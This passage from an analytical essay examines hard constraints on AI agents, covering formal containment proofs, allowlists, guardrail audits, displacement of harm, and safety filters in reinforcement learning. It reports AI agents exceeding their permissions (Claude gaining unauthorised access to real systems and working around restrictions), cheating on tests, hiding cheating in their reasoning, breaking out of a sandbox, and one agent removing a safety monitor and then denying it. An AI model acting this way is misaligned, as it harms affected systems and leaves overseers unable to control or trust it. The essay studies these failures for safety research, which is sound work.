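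The proof has an advantage over training and monitoring. Its assumptions do not become less plausible as models become more capable, because a more capable model still has to choose from the same set of actions. But with this policy, the theorem would also hold for an agent that sent every client's figures to the wrong person, provided the files were in the workspace and the email tool was on the allowlist. The method could support a better policy, since Π can refer to the state and the state could record whose file the agent had read, but someone would have to write that policy.

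The method does not cover requirements about the meaning of what a model writes, such as truthfulness. Hong and colleagues found a similar limit when they counted the requirements that code could enforce.

### What the theorem assumes

The result applies to a deployed system only under an assumption that Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. Every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the checked interface, and the model of the framework must represent it as an event. If a permitted tool can also open its own network connection, the theorem does not cover data that leaves through that connection. It also does not cover the effects of faults in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. The formal model leaves out timing and interactions between concurrent processes.

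Effect exclusivity is a bridging assumption, and engineers usually depend on a sandbox to make it true. Moon and Varshney call their guarantee "universal" and that of sandboxes only "empirical", but in practice the universal guarantee can depend on the empirical one. They partly acknowledge this by recommending both, with the sandbox limiting damage from faults and bypasses below the verified interface.

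A deployed system can fail if the proof that the implementation refines the abstract model fails, if some effect bypasses the interface, or if the policy doesn't capture the intended safety property. Dafny detects only the first problem, by rejecting the proof. If the policy misses the intended property, a correct proof can make people less likely to suspect the mistake.

### A safety condition that was true of an empty list

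The third kind of failure occurred in Moon and Varshney's own experiments. Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, so they had language models do most of it. A model that read the program might write a "safety property" that merely described what the program already did. To prevent this, the researchers normally used an *information barrier*, which let the model writing the property see the interface and a template of safety conditions, but not the program.

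Each specification also went through three checks before the final proof. The first confirmed that Dafny could read it. The second tested for vacuity by removing most of the proof's central condition and checking that the weakened proof failed. In the third, a language model inserted a plausible error into the proof, and the proof again had to fail.

The researchers ran this process on two agents, with and without the barrier. The first agent read files, which the template was designed to describe. The second retrieved documents to help answer questions, and the template had no fields for the data it used. With the barrier, the model described the second agent's behaviour using the template's existing fields, so the safety condition still constrained something. Without the barrier, the model detected that the template did not fit and left a field empty. This made the corresponding safety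 condition vacuously true, in the way that "every file on the list is inside the workspace" is true of a list that is always empty.

This specification passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted the proof. The gates had tested whether the proof as a whole depended on its central condition, but not whether each safety condition had anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney conclude that the gates are necessary but not sufficient. They propose also checking that the system can reach a state in which the relevant field is not empty, which in effect requires an interesting witness for each safety condition.

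One failure in four runs is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, and it occurred only when the researchers switched off the barrier they recommend. Still, the project had borrowed a vacuity test from the 2001 work at IBM. A developer who relies on a verified framework should therefore ask to see a run in which each safety condition has something to check.

### Why a general-purpose shell weakens the guarantee

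The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much each permitted action can do. At the accountancy firm, an interface that offers only send_statement(client) has 200 possible actions, and an engineer can work out the effect of every one.

A *shell* is a tool that runs any command its user types. An allowlist whose only entry is run_command(text) accepts about 10¹⁹⁸ different texts of 100 printable characters, and a command can delete a folder, start another program or write a new one. The agent still calls only tools on the list, by construction, but this excludes almost nothing that the shell's account has permission to do. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the guarantee is only as good as the restrictions on the shell itself.

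To inspect each command and reject dangerous ones, the framework would have to predict what a program will do before it runs. Amer and colleagues' theorem implies that no algorithm can do this in every case. A short list of exact commands avoids this problem by turning the shell back into a narrow interface, provided that none of those commands can start arbitrary programs.

Moon and Varshney summarise the advantage of narrow interfaces: "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." This is true, but the agent may be able to cause the same outcome through a different action. An agent without a "delete file" tool can still destroy a file's contents if it has a tool that overwrites files.

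A narrow interface also makes an agent less useful. The accountancy agent can manage with one tool, but a programming agent must run tests and use programs its designers did not foresee. Its developers may reasonably give it a shell and rely on a sandbox that contains only a copy of the project, with no passwords and no network connection. If the sandbox works, they can be confident that the agent's commands will not damage the original project. They still have to review the agent's code before using it, because it will run outside the sandbox. Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that their method scales to frameworks with dozens of kinds of action, and each additional kind requires more proof.

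### Rules that leave out equally sensitive operations

Even when an agent has no shell, a developer can easily overlook one of the ways it could perform a sensitive operation. Li and colleagues found many such gaps when they audited *agent skills*, packages of written instructions and sometimes code that teach an agent to do a particular job. For example, a skill may tell an agent how to manage a calendar and add that it must ask before deleting anything. The researchers call such a rule a *guardrail*. The agent reads these guardrails as text and can break them, so they are not hard constraints, but a developer who wanted to enforce them in code would start from the same text.

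On 7 March 2026 the researchers collected all 13,433 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. A keyword search reduced these to 3,890. A language model then selected skills that had explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and had working code. Removing duplicates left 402.

The researchers translated each guardrail into a forbidden pattern of events. For "deletions require confirmation", the pattern is a path from a user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A language model wrote requests that an ordinary user might make and varied them over up to 50 rounds, favouring variations that came closer to the forbidden pattern. The agent handled each request three times in a sandbox that simulated any lasting effects, and a program searched the record for the pattern.

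| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Collected from the marketplace | 13,433 |
| Left after the keyword search | 3,890 |
| Tested | 402 |
| Broke at least one safety rule | 120 (29.9%) |
| Had a previously unknown, security-relevant violation | 26 |

The 29.9% is a share of skills, not of requests. The method was designed to find the worst case, so a skill counted even if only one of many requests led to a violation. The sample included only skills with safety rules and sensitive operations, so the figure does not describe the whole marketplace. A language model labelled the recorded events, which could have introduced errors. When Li and colleagues submitted the paper, maintainers or the platform had confirmed three of the 26 cases, and a fourth had been marked as urgent.

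The researchers call the defect most relevant to allowlists "incomplete scope". One skill for managing remote computers requires confirmation before the agent adds a computer, but not before it removes one, creates access keys or changes file permissions. A smart-home skill has rules for its on, off and toggle commands but none for a more general command that can operate the same devices.

Enforcing these rules in code would not extend them to more operations. The first skill would always wait for confirmation before adding a computer, but it could still remove one without asking. A true allowlist is safer in this respect because it blocks every operation not on the list. If the developer forgets about removing computers, the agent cannot remove them, and the omission causes inconvenience instead of harm. But this advantage disappears if the list includes a general command, as it would in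 the smart-home skill, because one entry then covers operations the developer never considered.

The other defects that Li and colleagues describe also lie in how developers wrote the rules:

- Some rules assume that a person is sitting at a terminal to answer a prompt, although the agent communicates with its user through a chat.
- Some use words such as "confirm" or "sensitive" without defining them. In one case, an agent sent an email after the user had refused, on the grounds that the user had supplied the details earlier.
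- Some refer to scripts or lists that do not exist.
- Some appear so late in the instructions that the agent has already acted by the time it reaches them.
- Some contradict each other. A payment skill forbids collecting sensitive personal data, but its registration form requires a name, an email address and a telephone number.

A more careful reading of the rules would not have revealed all of these problems. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations, a language model had reviewed the guardrails and rated all of them as well written. Developers who turn such rules into code would have to resolve some of the ambiguities, since a program cannot wait for "confirmation" until someone has specified what counts as confirmation. They could still specify it badly, as with the airline rule that checked for the word "compensation".

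### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

An operator that finds too many gaps in a set of permissions can remove a whole capability instead. Anthropic, which develops Claude, did this in October 2026 after it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and withholds details that could expose weaknesses in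 the affected systems.

The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article, that it also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents. If the disconnection works, no model in an internal evaluation can submit a form to a real agency, even if it tries. This protects the websites much better than a list of forbidden actions would, because nobody has to foresee what the model might try.

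The guarantee covers only internal evaluations, not Anthropic's other internal uses of Claude, tests by outside organisations or use by customers. It also depends on the evaluations actually being offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems.

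Anthropic had difficulty establishing which tests had been connected to the internet. It first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of connected tests it had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic had begun to add other protections before October. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk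 internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and asked outside partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

Anthropic also advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in the model's instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the first sentence still applies, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the real websites it sees are part of the simulation.

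The access restrictions do not change what the model would do with a connection, and a clean record from offline evaluations cannot show whether Claude has become more willing to stop at a restriction. Anthropic similarly writes that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place."

Researchers can still study the model's tendencies in a simulated web by recording what it attempts there, but agents may behave differently in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation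 was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, raising or lowering it depending on whether the description was correct. Claude's behavior in a simulated web could therefore be better or worse than its behavior in real use.

Belief in a simulation does not fully explain Claude Mythos 5's offensive actions either. When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the earlier incidents to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The cases reported in October were milder, but according to Сизов they arose in tasks that involved searching online, so the tendency to work around restrictions is not limited to cybersecurity exercises.

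Turning off the internet may also lead agents to try more workarounds inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the target is offline or the task is impossible, and advises evaluators to confirm that every challenge can be solved. A test that relied on a live website needs an offline copy, or researchers may be measuring how the model responds to an impossible task.

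Anthropic has tried to change the tendency itself through training. It suspected that tasks that reward cheating had made its models more willing to cause harm in pursuit of a goal, and tested this by training a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. In April the company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of the incidents.

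Сизов reports that as of October, Anthropic still considered its alignment training insufficient for skills such as search and computer use. To justify reconnecting the evaluations, the company would need evidence from tests in which Claude encounters a restriction and can either work around it or stop.

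## Harm that moves elsewhere or drops out of sight

A harm can continue because a constraint doesn't cover it. A constraint can also move a harm elsewhere or make it harder to notice.

Suppose a company's AI assistant leaks confidential files 100 times a month by email and 20 times through a shared folder, and the company stops it from emailing files. If the folder leaks stay at 20, the constraint has prevented 100 leaks. If they rise to 90, 70 leaks have moved to the folder. This is *displacement*, the move from a blocked harmful option to a similar unblocked one. The block has still reduced the total from 120 to 90, but if the company counted only emails, it would think it had prevented 100 leaks instead of 30.

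*Concealment* occurs when a constraint hides evidence of a harm or a harmful tendency by removing its visible signs. If the company used to learn about leaks from people who received the wrong emails, it may not hear about the folder leaks, even if their number stays at 20.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The best-known argument for expecting displacement comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the website Arbital. He imagines programmers who build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers forbid this, so it plans to use cocaine, then a new drug that the bans don't cover, then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The AI keeps finding new plans because the bans don't change its goal.

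The argument has three premises:

1. The system searches for options that score highly by its own measure of value.
2. Harmful options resemble one another, so an option close to the blocked one is likely to be nearly as valuable to the system and nearly as harmful.
3. The block removes only some of these options, because the real world offers too many for the designers to list.

The best remaining option is therefore likely to be very similar to the blocked one. For example, suppose an online shop has an agent that manages its subscription pages and tries to get as many renewals as possible. The numbers in this example are invented.

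| Option | Value to the agent | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "cancel" button | 10 | 9 |
| Keep the button, but make it show a phone number that is answered one hour a week | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Offer a discount to customers who want to leave | 6 | 0 |

The agent removes the "cancel" button. The shop then adds a hard constraint requiring one on every page, and the agent switches to the phone number. The agent obeys the constraint perfectly, but the harm falls only from 9 to 8.5. The agent offers the discount only if the shop blocks both harmful options.

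The shop could avoid listing options if it could measure harm directly. An agent that maximised value minus half the harm would score removing the button at 5.5, the phone number at 5.55 and the discount at 6, so it would choose the discount. But the shop wrote a rule about buttons because it had no such measure.

Yudkowsky notes that people often respond to laws in the same way, by replacing a banned practice with one that is barely legal. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did something similar in the early 1980s, when he used it to design fleets for a naval wargame. It exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with fuel ships behind the lines. The organisers made such swaps slower, but Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One of these favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet.

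### When the argument fails

The first premise does not hold for a system that does not search hard for the best option. Suppose the shop's agent imitates human staff, and removes the button 1% of the time, uses the phone number 1% of the time and offers the discount 98% of the time. If the shop blocks the agent from removing the button and the other probabilities grow in proportion, as they do in constrained decoding, the agent will use the phone number only 1.01% of the time, and the expected harm falls by about half.

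The third premise is false if the block covers every harmful option. In Yudkowsky's example of noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check all the others and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The shop could require that every customer be able to cancel online with two clicks. This rule would exclude both harmful options in the table and many that nobody has thought of, but it would still allow a false warning that customers who cancel will lose their data.

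A narrow list of permitted options, such as discounts of up to 20%, also prevents displacement. Yudkowsky recommends such lists over lists of forbidden options, partly because a more capable system will find options that its designers never considered. A list that forbids every harmful option today may therefore be incomplete after an upgrade.

In the comments on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of this reasoning but thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system to maximise something, with penalties added for bad solutions, because that approach "looks totally doomed" to him. Yudkowsky replies that they may disagree about whether advanced agents will search for a maximum at all, and expects that even agents designed not to would end up doing so.

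The training of coding agents suggests that Christiano was too optimistic about what developers would build. Developers reward these agents for passing tests, discover that the agents can pass without doing the task, and close the loopholes one at a time. This training combines a simple target with a growing list of exclusions, even if the agents may not be maximisers in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Learning a general rule from patches

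Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has proposed that an AI system learn from the list of exclusions. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a patch, "don't break white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. After patches for blue, red and black vases, the robot ought to infer that it should not break any vases. Armstrong hopes that a system with enough varied patches could also infer rules that nobody had written, such as not imprisoning small children.

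One critic objected that the example is unrealistic, because a competent engineer would write the patch to cover all vases. Armstrong replied that he meant the patches only to illustrate the idea. The objection is fair for vases, but engineers can write a general patch only when they already know the category it should cover. The shop's managers may not realise that the missing button is one of many ways to obstruct customers.

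Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with exceptions for certain colours. A reply pointed out that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may explain its rewards more simply than any description of what those people want. Armstrong similarly worries that the system might just learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

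Even if the method works, it does not extend the guarantee to green vases. A mechanism outside the robot can enforce the patch for white vases, but the robot's inference about green ones is part of its learned policy and may be wrong.

### What coding agents do when a route is closed

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating with software tests altered to contradict the written task. An agent could pass only by violating the task description, which it had been told to put first. On one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

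The researchers then made the test files read-only, so that agents could no longer pass by editing them. This worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated that way, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Some of the remaining cheating would have happened anyway, so we can't tell whether any of it was displaced without knowing whether the other methods became more common once editing was impossible. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

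Letting agents stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Like a more attractive discount in the shop example, this honest alternative gives the agent a reason to avoid all the harmful options, including those that nobody has blocked.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly. Four protective measures together reduced the share of runs with cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The two most effective measures reduced cheating by 41.5% and 36.9% when used alone, so agents did not always switch to another form of cheating when one was blocked. In one case, o3 had copied its answers from a folder meant for the grading software, and it solved the task honestly after Thaman removed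 the folder.

Agents are more likely to cheat when honest work becomes harder. Thaman also ran more difficult versions of the tasks with the same opportunities for cheating, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Claude could be due to chance. In the shop example, making honest work harder is like lowering the value of the discount. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones. The two results are compatible because no honest solution could pass Zhong's tests at either difficulty, and an agent may need to understand a difficult program even to cheat on it.

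There is clearer evidence that newer models move from one route to the next. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 twenty difficult programming tasks in a sandbox with the known leaks closed. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. A model typically began with honest work and, when that stalled, searched the project's history for a later version that contained the solution. If it found nothing there, it searched less accessible storage and then the rest of the computer. Anthropic's October report describes a similar tendency in Claude, which mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

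Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the result does not show how often it happens in ordinary work. The count may also include some innocent searches, since programmers have legitimate reasons to look at installed software. But no thefts succeeded, so only the recorded attempts show that closing the leaks had not removed the tendency.

Displacement can also happen during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model first tried a cheating method that mostly failed. It then turned to honest solutions, which also earned little reward, and returned to cheating with a different, more effective method.

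Before training began, the developers of MiMo-V2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had an agent search the training environments for ways to cheat. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the agent found many that the developers had not observed in training and that their earlier clean-up had missed. They closed these and repeated the search until the agent found no more. This is much better than waiting for each exploit to appear, but a more capable model may still find exploits that the agent could not.

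### Lost records and fixed metrics

Gui could study the failed attempts because the test software recorded them. A constraint that blocks attempts without logging them is the simplest way to hide them. For instance, a motion safety filter may replace a command to accelerate with a command to brake. If the robot stores only the commands that reach its motors, its record will look like careful driving.

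A transcript of everything an agent read and wrote may still be an incomplete record of a test. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a recording system for agent tests, notes that transcripts alone don't show which storage the agent could access, which of its actions took effect on the host computer, or where its score came from. The system therefore records this information in the infrastructure around the agent.

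A metric that a constraint fixes at 100% can also hide a change in the system's behavior. Suppose a filter catches every card number in a chatbot's replies. Before filtering, one reply in 100,000 contains a card number, and an update raises this to one in 1,000. The share of clean replies after the filter stays at 100%, as does the share of valid outputs under an enforced schema. Counting card numbers before the filter would reveal the hundredfold increase.

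### Policies that train behind a filter

The third route to concealment begins during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a policy tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Engineers often use a motion safety filter to keep a robot from crashing while it learns. The policy may come to depend on the filter, and nobody will notice as long as the filter stays on.

For example, when the delivery robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 3 metres from an obstacle, its filter requires it to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. Whether the policy's command is to keep the same speed or to accelerate, the filter replaces it with braking at 0.5 m/s². Both commands earn the same reward, so the policy does not learn that accelerating is more dangerous. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

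Researchers can measure the dependence by testing a policy with the filter and again without it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, did this for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. Both teams also tried reducing the policy's reward whenever the filter intervened. The table gives success rates. Its docking and pendulum rows are for one of the learning methods and one of the filters that Hamilton and colleagues tested.

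| Task | Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Never filtered | not reported | 51.4% |
| Navigation | Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
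| Pendulum | Filter, with or without penalty | 100% | 100% |

With the filter on, the two navigation policies trained with it had nearly identical success rates, 98.8% and 99.0%. When the researchers removed the filter, the policy that had also been trained with a penalty succeeded more than twice as often as the one trained with the filter alone, which did even worse than a policy that had never had a filter. A policy trained with the penalty but no filter succeeded 91.9% of the time, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement in unfiltered performance. The filter helped mainly by preventing collisions during training.

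Hamilton and colleagues found that agents only sometimes become dependent on the filter. Dependence varied with the task and even with the random numbers used in training, and was less likely with a penalty. The pendulum policies did not depend on the filter at all.

A high success rate can also hide a loss of safety. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used a safety filter while training three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. With a standard learning method, all the robots reached their goals after the researchers removed the filter, but 98.3% of the test runs included a collision. The filter had kept the consequences of unsafe actions, and the situations just before a collision, out of the training data.

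The researchers solved this by generating such situations artificially and training the policy to imitate the filter's response to them. Collisions fell to zero when the policy ran without the filter. When they used the same policy for 16 robots without retraining it, 7% of runs had a collision, compared with 100% for policies that had not learned from the filter in this way.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that training a drone with a safety filter had large benefits but left it dependent on the filter. Training with the filter, a penalty for corrections and safe starting positions reduced the share of training steps that broke a safety limit from 82.8% to 0.22%. With the filter on, the drone scored 214 out of a possible 250 for following its course, compared with 200 for a policy trained without these changes. Without the filter,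 the drone's score dropped to 31.

A penalty ten times as heavy removed this drop on average. The mean score was about 211 with or without the filter, although scores without it varied much more. Even then, the drone sometimes broke its safety limits when the filter was off. These violations did not show up in the score, which measured only how closely the drone followed a course that extended slightly beyond those limits.

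### Whether dependence matters if the filter stays

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not regard dependence on the filter as a problem if the filter remains in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this view with a proof that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, provided that the same filter stays in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. That work also treats it as critical that the same filter is used during and after training.

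*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may never learn to act safely if a filter is added only after training. Adding the filter then can also lower the policy's score, which fell from 222 to 200 in the drone experiment.

Dependence on the filter does matter if the filter's bridging assumptions fail. On wet pavement, the delivery robot's filter brakes too late because it overestimates the braking force. The error may do no harm if the policy has learned to slow down early and rarely needs the filter, but a policy that relies on the filter will approach every obstacle too fast and may hit the first one. An engineer who expects two layers of protection, the policy and the filter, may have only one, and tests with the filter on will not reveal the difference.

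### What a log of interventions can reveal

A defender of hard constraints can reply that a constraint which records its interventions reveals more than it hides. Without a filter, a robot's dangerous command may cause an accident, or it may go unnoticed because nobody is in the way. A filter with a log records every command it corrects. If one in 200 of those commands would have caused an accident, the operator gets about 200 warnings for each accident avoided.

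*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes training a simulated car to drift. The safety filter made large corrections early in training and fewer later, as the policy learned to propose safer actions. These results cover only three illustrative episodes, but they show how a log of corrections can be used to track what a policy has learned while the filter keeps the car within its limits. The navigation and drone experiments used the same information in penalties to train the policy.

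The reply is convincing if somebody reads the log and the log covers the routes that matter. Most of the coding experiments depended on such records. But a drop in interventions can be misleading. Suppose the shop's constraint blocks 40 attempts to remove the "cancel" button in its first week and none in its fourth. The agent may have learned to treat customers fairly, or it may have switched to the phone number, which the constraint does not detect.

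Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also hide the misconduct without stopping it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), even models instructed not to cheat learned to do so, and they often disguised it in their written reasoning.

The shop therefore needs a measure that does not depend on the button rule, such as the share of customers trying to cancel who succeed within a day. If that share stays low while the number of blocked attempts falls to zero, customers are still being obstructed, and the shop should look for the new method.

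## What a hard constraint may be credited with

Engineers relied on hard constraints long before anyone applied them to AI. Around 1680 the physicist Denis Papin fitted a safety valve to a steam cooker. A weight held the valve shut until the steam pressure was high enough to lift it and let steam out. Modern relief valves work on the same principle, usually with a spring instead of a weight. Engineers have long relied on interlocks too. A switch in a microwave oven's door cuts the power when the door opens, regardless of who opens it or why.

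### The case for hard constraints

A cap of 500 euros on each of an agent's payments works whether the model is honest, mistaken or acting on an attacker's instructions, so the company that sets it does not need to know which. A relief valve likewise works whatever raised the pressure. The containment proof by Moon and Varshney extends this protection furthest, since it covers every action that the agent's interface can express.

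The cap is independent of the model only while the model cannot tamper with it. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An operator therefore has to enforce the cap somewhere the agent cannot change it.

Testing gives weaker assurance than a hard constraint and takes more work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests that if a driverless car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing the test. For 95% confidence, the company would need about three million miles without a failure. It would have to repeat the test after a major software update, or if other drivers began to behave differently around its cars. A speed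 cap in the motor controller still holds after either change.

People can also inspect a hard constraint. An auditor can read a ten-line payment check and dispute the 500-euro figure, but cannot do the same with a model's billions of parameters. Most of the ways a simple mechanism can fail are also known, whereas a learned policy may fail on an input that nobody thought to try. For example, a relief valve can stick, be too small for the boiler, or be tied down, so an inspector has a short list of things to check.

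The success of relief valves supports some constraints on AI more than others. Excess pressure bursts boilers, and the valve acts directly on pressure. A payment cap limits financial loss almost as directly, although an agent could split a large payment into small ones. A list of banned words acts much less directly on the harm that a hateful post does, so the success of relief valves is little reason to trust it.

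### Judgment where the rules run out

In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

The Model Spec, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against both too much literalism and too much independence. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases people did not anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

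Good judgment could cover some of the gaps that constraints leave. The new Spec prohibits the model from bypassing a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly, which would prevent much displacement if the model obeyed. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Spec also sets firm safety boundaries, but these are hard constraints only where something outside the model enforces them. Mowshowitz says that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

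A hard constraint can block an action that good judgment would allow. Suppose a bank's agent cannot send more than 5,000 euros without an employee's approval, and at midnight a customer asks it to pay an 8,000-euro hospital deposit. A sensible person might pay at once, but a fraudster could tell the same story. If a delay costs a genuine customer the equivalent of 50 euros and a fraud costs 8,000, the bank does better without the limit only if the agent would let through fewer than one fraud for every 160 genuine payments. The bank can estimate this ratio while the limit is in force by recording what the agent would have done. The ratio may worsen if the bank removes the limit, because fraudsters will learn which stories work.

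Often, though, rules and judgment address different harms. The bank has good reason to set a hard payment limit, because the agent's good judgment cannot guarantee that it will never make the rare, very costly mistake of emptying an account. Relying on judgment for the quality of the advice also makes sense, because no simple rule could stop the agent from misleading a customer about a mortgage. OpenAI combines rules and judgment in a similar way. According to Constantin, most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

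### Whether anyone can specify harm well enough for a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to cover the effects of a machine's outputs on people, not only the outputs themselves. Their framework, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the world model contains the domain assumptions D, and the specification serves as the requirement R.

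Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person's life. A rule against advice the model *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what the model believes. Engineers can use a measurable proxy for harm, but a proxy that works in normal conditions may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it.

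Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs apply only to a simplified model of the world. Engineers on the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that the spacecraft would land safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, similarly objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to list specific threats and examine each one directly.

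The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, as the example of DNA synthesisers shows. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal to require proof that whatever these machines make is safe for humans, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues include a more modest version among their easier tasks, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Engineers could prove this for a fixed list of sequences. But the proof protects people only if the list includes every sequence that could do serious harm, and biologists do not know enough to write such a list.

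Nora Ammann, who contributed to the original paper, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A world model does not have to be exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which includes everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that could not. For instance, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees will not overheat. Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

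Using a cautious model works well for temperatures, but it makes it harder to prove anything safe. If a model allows for every way a patient might misread medical advice, it will include some misreadings that harm the patient. The verifier would then reject almost all medical advice.

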